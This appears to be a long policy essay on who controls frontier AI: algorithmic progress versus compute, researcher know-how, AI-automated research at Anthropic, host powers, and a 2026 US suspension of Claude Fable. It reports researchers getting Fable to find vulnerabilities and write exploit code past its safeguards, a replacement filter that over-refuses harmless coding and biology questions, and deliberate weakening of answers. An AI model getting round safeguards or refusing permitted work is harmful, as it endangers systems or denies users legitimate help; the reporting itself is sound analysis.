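Some important methods save a larger proportion of compute for some developers than for others. Separating compute from methods assumes that the proportion is the same for everyone. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where those gains came from.

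The researchers took a small modern model, swapped out one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together gave a predicted 21.7-fold gain in efficiency over the older design used for comparison, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold. These experiments could explain only a tiny part of the 22,000-fold gain.

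The team then compared two designs at a range of sizes. The Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, underlies nearly all current language models. The LSTM, an older design, processes text one token after another. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to typical 2023 compute levels gave a factor of 352 for an early Transformer. By contrast, the post-2017 Transformer improvements the team tested helped about equally at every size.

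The team's calculations suggest another gain that varies with scale, which comes from how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, a team including Kaplan advised putting most additional compute into larger models. Two years later, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla project showed that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction produced a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scales, if developers had been following the earlier advice.

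They could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. The two changes whose value depends on how much compute a developer has multiply to a gain of about 1,300 times (352 × 3.7). On a logarithmic scale, that is 88 per cent of the explained progress (log(1,300) ÷ log(3,360) = 0.88).

That percentage rests on a very long extrapolation. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the team projected its results across about five orders of magnitude. The exact factor of 352 isn't well supported, though other work provides good evidence that Transformers have an advantage at larger scale.

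If the pattern is right, publishing a method can widen the gap between developers. Google published the Transformer for anyone to use. With it, a university training tiny models might have cut its compute needs by a factor of eight, while a company training at the 2023 frontier cut its needs by a factor of hundreds.

### How fast do methods improve?

The more recent *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year, so a developer would need a thirty-sixth as much after two years. The 7.5-fold shared gain that Mertens and colleagues found works out at about 3.5 times a year, but this leaves out the gains each company kept to itself.

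Epoch AI collected estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year, including their margins of error. The author's best guess is 10, with a likely range of 2 to 50. The estimates vary so widely because most require the training compute of many models, which closed developers rarely publish.

Estimates also differ depending on which models are compared. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a much higher estimate for developers catching up to a level others have already reached. A commenter objected that its starting points include models such as Grok 3 and Llama, whose makers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods. An inefficient model is much easier to beat with less compute than a leading Claude or GPT model is.

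Much of this progress comes from better data rather than from algorithms in the usual sense. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on combinations of the two. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training procedures made it 3.7 times as efficient. They worked at only 10^19 FLOP, where changes such as Chinchilla's would hardly show. Still, a company that publishes its model design but keeps its data private may be holding back the more valuable part.

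### Testing an idea can take a frontier cluster

Developers have to discover a method before anyone can publish it, and discovery also takes chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design saves 10 per cent of the computation in a run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient.

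At the chip speed assumed earlier, a laboratory with 1,000 H100s could finish the small run in about four minutes, but it might easily mistake the 10 per cent gain for random variation and drop the idea. The large run would take the laboratory about 290 days, compared with three days for a company with 100,000 chips.

Real experiments show the same danger. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested several well-known methods on small language models of two sizes. Methods that help at any scale made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. The methods they had classified as dependent on scale made the smaller model worse and had almost no net effect on the larger one. A small laboratory that relied on such a test would have rejected methods that work well in frontier models.

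Experiments on small models also contributed to the mistaken 2020 advice on model size, according to later research cited by Gundlach and colleagues. Following such advice would waste compute on every large run until someone with enough chips discovered the error.

Developers can test an idea on several small models and extrapolate the trend to full size. This works well when the trend is steady, and it lets groups with few chips make useful discoveries. Developing the Transformer didn't require a modern cluster. But a developer considering a $200 million training run with a new method will want evidence from close to that scale.

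*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which the speed of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, a laboratory with equally good researchers but a hundredth of the R&D compute would progress at about an eighth of the speed. The exponents are assumptions, so this is only an illustration.

### How long does an advantage last?

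DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is a good example of how published methods can reduce the computing power needed to train a model. Sanderson and colleagues note that it took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on somewhat better chips and performed no better. DeepSeek published its main techniques, which included a more compact way of storing information about earlier text (multi-head latent attention), a design with many small subnetworks ("experts"), and arithmetic at lower precision.

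Seven months later, Moonshot used the same kind of attention and a similar arrangement of experts in Kimi K2. The papers saved Moonshot some research, but it still had to pay to train a model with a trillion parameters.

Secrecy didn't protect OpenAI's reasoning method for long either. OpenAI said that o1 relied on large-scale reinforcement learning but kept the details private. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which it had trained by rewarding correct answers to problems that software could check, mainly in maths and code. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up using less training compute than OpenAI.

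By selling the product, OpenAI had revealed the most valuable fact, that the approach worked. A competitor then knew where to look and had reason to keep trying after early failures. This may be a general weakness of secret methods, because a company can't profit from a much better model without showing everyone that such a model is possible.

However, one famous case is weak evidence that secrets always leak quickly, because outsiders hear only about the methods that somebody reproduced. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, which, if correct, suggests that some methods stay secret longer. Hundreds of small choices about data and reinforcement learning tasks are also harder to guess than a single big idea, and product demonstrations don't reveal them.

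### What publishing a method changes

Published methods help people run and adapt models. A technique that reduces memory use lets the same server serve more users or run a better model. Other developers learned from the published recipe for R1 how to train reasoning into models they already had.

Better methods also greatly reduce the compute needed to build good models below the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell about 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Part of that saving came from reusing a larger model. Nvidia cut it down to make Minitron and used distillation to restore its skills, and the compute figure appears to leave out the larger model's training.

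For building the next frontier model, publishing methods is cosmetic for almost everyone, because almost nobody has the chips to use them at that scale. But it can make a real difference to the few developers who do. A company with 100,000 chips and mediocre methods would gain a great deal if Anthropic published its full recipe, and it would gain more if Kaplan is right about 2026 than if the older regression still holds. This is the strongest reason to think that secrecy protects the leaders from each other, since the cost of chips already protects them from everyone else.

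Publishing a method shortens the time for which control over who may use an existing model matters, though it doesn't give anyone that control. If the sixfold yearly improvement continues for three years and the methods become public, a training run that would take 1,000 H100s eight years today would take them about two weeks. A university could then train a model as capable as one that a company now refuses to share, although the company would probably have a much better one by then.

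## How much control do researchers carry?

A company with enough chips and every published method would still need people who know how to use them. Papers mostly describe what worked, but researchers also remember what failed, how they rescued a failing training run, and why they tested one idea before another. Companies can't release this knowledge the way they release code, and it spreads mainly when people change jobs.

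### What the papers leave out

During pretraining the loss normally falls smoothly, but sometimes it jumps. This happened repeatedly to PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Google described in 2022. The engineers went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before each jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. That worked, but the data alone didn't cause the jumps, because the same batches caused no trouble when the engineers tried them at another point in training.

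Meta published the full logbook for its OPT-175B model the same year. Hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the training run by hand at least 35 times in two months. So people can write this kind of knowledge down, but a reader with different chips and a different model still has to judge which fixes apply. Few companies want to publish their failures, because rivals could then avoid the same dead ends.

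Judgement is even harder to write down. *When AI builds itself* says Anthropic's researchers are still better than its models at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to abandon an approach.

The sociologist Harry Collins documented a similar problem in 1974. He interviewed scientists in British laboratories who were trying to copy a new kind of laser, and found that nobody had managed it from published descriptions alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

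In AI, that contact usually means hiring. Anthropic's founders, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, left OpenAI around the end of 2020. By 2023 they had raised a great deal of money for chips and were selling a rival model. California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids departing researchers to take files, but they still remember which experiments failed. Such non-compete agreements can be enforceable in Britain. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some departing staff there not to work for a rival for up to a year. After a year, much of what they knew would be out of date.

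### What did Meta's money buy?

In 2025 companies paid very high prices for this knowledge. Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, whose founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead its AI work. The New York Times reported that a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, accepted about $250 million from Meta over four years. Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hire its chief executive and some of its staff, without buying the company. The Scale and Windsurf deals included more than people, so only part of each price was for talent.

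Deitke's package seems less strange when compared with Meta's computing power. At $3 per chip-hour, its $62.5 million a year would rent about 2,400 H100s. Meta's frontier AI group was using the equivalent of roughly a million H100s at the end of 2025, so a researcher who made them all a quarter of one per cent more productive would be worth the money. The same person would be worth far less to a university with 1,000 chips, so the companies with the most compute can outbid everyone else for people too.

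Meta's previous flagship, Llama 4, disappointed many developers in April 2025. A year later the reorganised group released Muse Spark and then the stronger Muse Wonder, but neither took the lead from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Some of the new hires had left within weeks. Meta's money and chips were enough to build a competitive team in about a year, which is quick, but not to reach the frontier.

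### DeepSeek didn't need to hire from America

In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, tested whether a Chinese company had to recruit from American laboratories to get the essential knowledge. They traced the careers of more than 200 researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had only ever studied or worked in China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, many of them for only about a year.

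An author list doesn't show who contributed what, and a few people with the right experience could have taught their colleagues. DeepSeek's staff could also read American papers and use American models. Still, the study is good evidence that a capable group with chips can work out for itself much of what papers omit.

Other Chinese companies seem to have done so too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, yet Z.ai's models were good enough for Hugging Face to rely on in an emergency. Unwritten knowledge gives the leaders a head start, but a competitor can rebuild it with enough time and experiments.

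### Can staff steer a laboratory?

The strongest evidence that researchers carry control comes from OpenAI. On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within a week, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but the company would have had almost no staff if the employees had carried out their threat.

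The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to much of its technology, so the staff could expect to carry on with similar work. If no company with chips had made an offer, a mass resignation would have stopped OpenAI's research and left the researchers nowhere to continue it. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk.

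They used their power to restore a leader, a much simpler demand than a change in research policy. Six months later Jan Leike resigned and complained publicly that his team had struggled to get compute. Although he had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, he couldn't secure the chips he thought it needed by acting alone.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI workers signed a petition on pacing AI development. It put their concern on record, but it is hard to credit it with changing what laboratories did. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Staff opinion may have influenced him, though he had his own reasons for concern. Anthropic's progress was still speeding up in October.

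The OpenAI letter came from nearly everyone at one company and asked for something the board could do that day. Slowing an industry requires competitors to agree, because a laboratory that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to the others. A petition can make agreement easier to reach, but it has much less force than a threat by 700 employees to leave.

### How much of the research does AI do?

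Threatening to leave gives staff leverage only while the company needs them. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The average engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic has also tested its models' research judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human's choice 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 beat it 64 per cent of the time. The results show improvement, but they don't show that Claude has better judgement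 than Anthropic's researchers, because the test only used moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. They also received other information, including training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR list quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

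METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and then, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

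METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Readers can't check the 80 per cent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR took no payment for the work, but one member of its team discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict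 reviewed the person's work.

A pseudonymous researcher, writing in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's report, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and progress in Anthropic's public models sped up similarly about a year later. Perhaps Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, in which case AI assistants might have contributed little to the speedup. This explanation fits the public scores well. It fits less well with METR's view that AI's contribution grew after late 2025, but the evidence for that view is redacted.

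### Did the AI do it, or the chips?

Tadepalli accepts METR's estimate of the speed-up but disputes how to attribute it. If AI lets researchers produce ideas faster, a sensible company will also give them more chips to test those ideas, and the chips will contribute to the speed-up.

Suppose AI makes research labour K times as productive and the company also multiplies its R&D compute by K. Tadepalli's formula then gives:

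speed of progress = K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55 per cent of the gain and compute 45 per cent. Multiplying labour's share by METR's 80 per cent gives AI labour 44 per cent of the whole acceleration (0.55 × 80 = 44). The table converts the percentages into factors that multiply to 1.9.

| Source | Share of the acceleration | Speed-up from this source alone |
|---|---|---|
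| AI labour | 44% | 1.33 times |
| Extra R&D compute | 36% | 1.26 times |
| Everything else | 20% | 1.14 times |

K is about 1.67 here, so Anthropic would have needed 67 per cent more R&D compute than it would otherwise have had. A company whose compute spending quadruples each year adds that much in under five months. Tadepalli's scenario is therefore quite feasible, but nobody has published figures showing that it happened. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments.

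Growth in R&D compute also doesn't explain the acceleration by itself. Laboratories were already adding chips quickly before it began, and they needed to, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Compute can explain the faster progress only if it grew faster than its old trend. Anthropic's records of how it divided its chips would show whether that happened.

The calculation also assumes that each additional chip costs about the same, but a company short of chips has to take them from customers or pay more for them. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives Tadepalli's replies. AI labour would earn the full 80 per cent only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. If Anthropic was instead slow to move its chips, it would have had to make less than a third of the best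 adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds that implausible for a company so preoccupied with compute.

Another way to defend the 80 per cent figure is to change the exponents. If labour mattered nine times as much as compute, AI would earn 72 per cent. Tadepalli replies that companies spend more on R&D compute than on staff, which suggests that labour's exponent should be below 0.55. That would be good evidence if companies always spent in proportion to what each input contributes, but great researchers are scarce, and spending more can't quickly change that.

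Part of the disagreement is about how much to attribute to AI. If the extra experiments were worth running only because AI had made them easy to set up, then in one sense AI caused the whole 80 per cent, which may be what METR meant. Tadepalli's split is more useful for judging control, because a laboratory that had the same AI but couldn't get more chips would have gained only a factor of 1.33, far less than Anthropic did.

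The split also changes how productive the researchers must have become. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that compute did not grow faster than before and that labour and experiment compute matter equally. Under those assumptions, the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour. She estimates that methods improved two to three times as fast, so labour would have to be four to nine times as productive. She suggests about ten times today, since a faster pace gets harder to maintain. If experiment compute had grown in step with labour, the estimate of four to nine times would fall to two to three.

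### Could AI researchers do without more chips?

Tadepalli's formula sets no upper limit on what labour can do. With unlimited AI researchers, progress would become infinitely fast even on a fixed number of chips. Many economists would use a more general formula that allows for bottlenecks:

speed = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and compute stays at 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the speed approaches (½)^(1/ρ). This limit is 32 times today's pace for ρ = −0.2, but only twice today's pace for ρ = −1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a figure of about 30 for ρ = −0.2.

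Nobody knows the right value. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fitted a model of this kind to data from leading laboratories and got opposite answers depending on whether it allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. When it did, compute and labour seemed to need each other. The earlier evidence that some methods pay off only at large scale also suggests this. A limit of 32 would still permit enormous acceleration, so bottlenecks are a stronger reason to expect chip owners to gain influence than to expect progress to stop.

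### Who gains when research is automated?

Today, skilled people are essential for building the next frontier model, but they can't do it without somebody else's chips. Their knowledge can turn a company that already has the other inputs into a serious competitor, as it did for Anthropic and to some extent for Meta. Running and adapting models takes fewer experts, and a hospital can often hire a contractor or use published tools. Researchers have little direct say over who gets access to a model. They had strong indirect influence at OpenAI, where they decided who would lead the company, but they needed nearly everyone to act together.

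Automation will probably weaken most researchers' influence. A company whose AI can write the code and run the experiments would be hurt less by a walkout of the people who used to do that work. It may also keep more of the knowledge that researchers now leave unwritten, because when an AI agent tries an idea and fails, the attempt can stay in the company's private logs for later agents to find. A rival can't get those logs by hiring the company's researchers.

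At first, the few people who choose research directions may become more powerful, because each of their decisions will guide far more work. Their advantage will last only as long as AI judgement remains worse than theirs. After that, control would rest mainly with whoever owns the compute and whoever owns the best internal model, which may be different companies. Anthropic, for example, has the model but rents most of its chips.

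If researchers are becoming less important, one of the first signs would be a fall in their pay as a share of research spending, except perhaps for those at the very top. Departures would be a better test. Losing a whole team should slow a laboratory less than it would have in 2023, and a new company founded by famous researchers should struggle to catch up even with plenty of chips, because it would lack a strong internal model to do the work.

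The most direct test would be for an AI lab to give some teams its newest model and others last year's, give all of them equal compute for experiments, and compare how many useful improvements each group found. Repeating this with different amounts of compute would show whether the model or the chips mattered more. Only the leading developers could run this test, and after Anthropic's redactions there is little reason to expect them to publish the results voluntarily.

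## Who decides which users reach a model?

Several companies often share the work of making a trained model available to users, and each can turn users away.

### Seven ways to reach a model

| Channel | Example | Who can close it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's app | ChatGPT | The developer | Rival apps, and sometimes the same model through an API |
| The developer's API | Anthropic's Claude Platform | The developer | Cloud marketplaces, if the developer still supplies them |
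| Cloud marketplace | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry | The cloud company or the developer | Other clouds |
| App store or device default | Apple's App Store, Siri | The device maker | The developer's website |
| Routing service | OpenRouter | The service, or the hosts behind it | Direct accounts with those hosts |
| Download site | Hugging Face | The site | Existing copies and other sites |
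| Use inside the laboratory | Unreleased models | The developer | Nothing, for outsiders |

A government can also order companies in its territory to close any of these channels, but the effect depends on which ones stay open. In January 2025 DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores in Italy, just after the country's privacy regulator demanded information about the company's use of personal data. Italians could still download R1's weights. Download sites also can't recall copies that people already have. After Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive online forum, in 2022, anyone with the file could still keep it and pass it on.

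It isn't always obvious who runs a model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Google Cloud offers one form of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages.

### What a host decides every day

Whoever hosts a model writes its system prompt, sets its filters and price, keeps its logs, and decides when to replace it. Customers agree to these terms when they sign up, but the host can usually change them later.

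Anthropic used several of these powers with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. It required all customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could study jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this rule had "real costs" with customers. A hospital that can't let another company store patient data, for example, might have had to give up the model. Anthropic also deliberately weakened Fable's answers to questions about building powerful AI models, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. This limited how much customers could learn from Fable about competing with Anthropic.

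A change to a price plan can have the same effect as a ban. The infrastructure company Telnyx ran 1,000 AI agents on one of Anthropic's best models through a subscription that cost $200 per employee. *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) recounts that Anthropic then stopped allowing that kind of third-party use. Hosts can also change terms in the customer's favour. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $50 for Fable 5.1.

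A host makes the same decisions about a model with public weights. A company that serves Kimi K3 can log every prompt, add its own filter or ban a customer. It can also compress the model to save money, so two hosts may sell noticeably different products under one name. In September 2025 Moonshot published a tool for comparing other hosts' versions of Kimi K2 with its own, because some of those versions made more mistakes when using software tools. Customers are protected because another host can offer the same weights on different terms. Fable's customers could switch sellers, but Anthropic still controlled the supply.

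### Reading a system prompt doesn't let you change it

xAI, the developer of Grok, began publishing the chatbot's system prompts in May 2025, after Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. Two months later, anyone could read a new line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. The "MechaHitler" posts followed within days. Readers could point to the line and complain, but only xAI could delete it.

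xAI did delete it. The company later put most of the blame on some older instructions, which it said an update had brought back by mistake. Outsiders couldn't check that explanation, because they could see the prompts xAI chose to publish but not everything its servers sent to the model.

Publishing the prompt still helped, because journalists could ask about a specific sentence instead of guessing why the chatbot had changed, and bad publicity gave xAI a reason to act. But this pressure only works when enough people care. A user who dislikes an ordinary instruction, such as one telling a chatbot to keep its answers short, can do little except ask for longer answers or leave.

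API customers have more control because they write their own system prompts, though the provider's filters still apply. Someone who runs downloaded weights can change both.

### How the US government stopped access to Claude

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of organisations that maintain critical infrastructure, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. On 9 June it released two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model. Anyone could use Fable, which had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic restricted it to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

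Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials that week, a source told Reuters (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, The Straits Times, 2026).

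Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The order used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Steptoe explains that US rules treat giving a foreign national access in the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export".

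The order didn't bar Americans, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone. Outlook Business reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted in Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own app and API the next day. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft waited longer.

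Anthropic brought the model back with a newly trained filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. When the filter blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic admits in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Some users complained that Fable now refused basic biology questions as well. The government had thus changed what users everywhere could get from Fable by negotiating with one company for two weeks.

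Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the exploit code. If that's right, withdrawing Fable took very little away from attackers, which weakens the case for the order. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government may have worried more about what else the same trick might unlock than about the flaws in the report. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the government's thinking who accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" about the release. Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of testing had found no general way to bypass the safeguards.

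### What customers did

Over the weekend, more than a hundred security and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. They argued that it had taken the best models away from the people defending computer systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

Foreign users had less influence over Washington. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost access to Fable. The EU's cybersecurity agency had been invited to join Glasswing but learned that it would no longer get access. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that politicians across Europe called for the continent to build its own models. That would be slow, as the European Commission's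 plan, published nine days before the order, aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years.

Open-weight developers moved faster. Shen's *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (2026) reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown, and that its founder advertised the model's openness. The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists four open models that businesses could use as a second source for coding, from Z.ai, Moonshot and the Canadian company Cohere. Microsoft and other companies considered offering Chinese models on their platforms, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*.

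For most work, though, the easiest replacement was another closed model. Anthropic's older models stayed online, and so did OpenAI's. Fable had been available for only three days, so few businesses could have built anything that depended on it. An order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would have done far more damage.

It was harder to find a replacement model for the most advanced security work. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and its partners couldn't download anything equivalent. Some partners could fall back on the older Mythos Preview, which the public didn't have. Cisco and the security company Dragos told Bloomberg that they had kept it.

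### Who turned out to hold the power?

The US government could stop access to a model it hadn't built and didn't host, without needing a new law. Its letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic objected publicly but complied within hours.

Anthropic decided how to comply with the order. The worldwide shutdown resulted partly from the order and partly from how Anthropic had set up its accounts, since a company that already checked passports could have kept its American customers. Anthropic also restored the models on its own channels before restoring them on its cloud partners' channels.

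Amazon, which is Anthropic's supplier, investor and competitor, had less direct influence. Acting alone, it could only have removed Fable from its marketplace. By taking its findings to the government, it contributed to a shutdown everywhere, including on Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Nobody has shown that Amazon wanted that outcome, and it had reason not to, since it earns money when people use Claude. It later helped Anthropic review the report.

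If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, the same order could have stopped American hosts from serving foreigners, but it couldn't have switched off a copy on a hospital's server in London. If someone had removed that copy's safeguards, the hospital would also have kept a model without them, which is why Anthropic would never have published the weights.

The order had effects beyond Anthropic. An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) that his company had to work "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol.

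Developers can refuse the government too. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon wanted a version of Claude without the safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic declined to supply one. In February the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using its products. Anthropic kept its terms but lost the Pentagon as a customer. Giving up a sale wasn't an option in June, because the government was then acting as a regulator.

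### Do three companies carry 88 per cent of API use?

Each company's decisions matter more when fewer companies sell access. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) puts three providers' share of US businesses' API use at roughly 88 per cent. Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote it, works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and benefits if readers worry about dependence on closed ones.

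In a survey published in late 2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures asked about 500 people who make decisions about AI at US companies and estimated that Anthropic had 40 per cent of the market, OpenAI 27 and Google 21. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the ranking. Those three shares alone put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, at about 0.28 or more, which makes the market about as concentrated as Hugging Face downloads were in 2021.

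Menlo's individual shares are estimates of spending, and spending exaggerates the importance of expensive models. In July 2026, about 750,000 words of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable and 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A company that bought that much from each would get half its words from Anthropic but pay it 98 per cent of the money. API figures also leave out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines. That helps explain why SlashData found that nearly as many developers had open models in production as closed ones.

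The estimate is also a year old and predates Kimi K3. It is reasonable evidence that three companies received most of what American businesses spent on APIs in 2025. It doesn't establish that they process 88 per cent of the work today, and it doesn't cover other countries or consumer apps.

The 88 per cent also counts model developers, although many customers buy through a cloud marketplace. Google operates in both markets. Even the routing services, which make it easy to change supplier, are becoming part of larger companies. Mozilla notes that in August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter.

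### Who chooses the assistant on a phone?

Most people use whatever model comes with their device and never compare APIs. Apple has more than two billion devices in use but has struggled to build a competitive language model. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models, including the ones behind Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini. Apple had considered other suppliers, and Siri could already pass questions to ChatGPT.

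An iPhone owner can still install ChatGPT or Claude. But an outside app doesn't get the same place on the side button or the same access to messages and calendars as the built-in assistant, and many people won't look for one. Apple's decision therefore gave Google's technology an enormous audience of users who didn't have to choose it.

The payments between Apple and Google suggest how much each needed the other. Bloomberg had reported that Apple was planning to pay about $1 billion a year for Gemini. In 2022 Google paid Apple $20 billion to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. Google was willing to pay for the audience because search earns advertising money from every user. An assistant mostly costs money to run, so Apple paid for the model, but the price looks low for a company of its size. Apple could bargain because several good models were available.

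Courts have started to treat defaults as a source of power in AI. In September 2025, the judge in the US government's case over Google's search monopoly barred Google from exclusive distribution deals, including for its Gemini app. Apple can still choose Gemini, but Google can't pay Apple to exclude rivals.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

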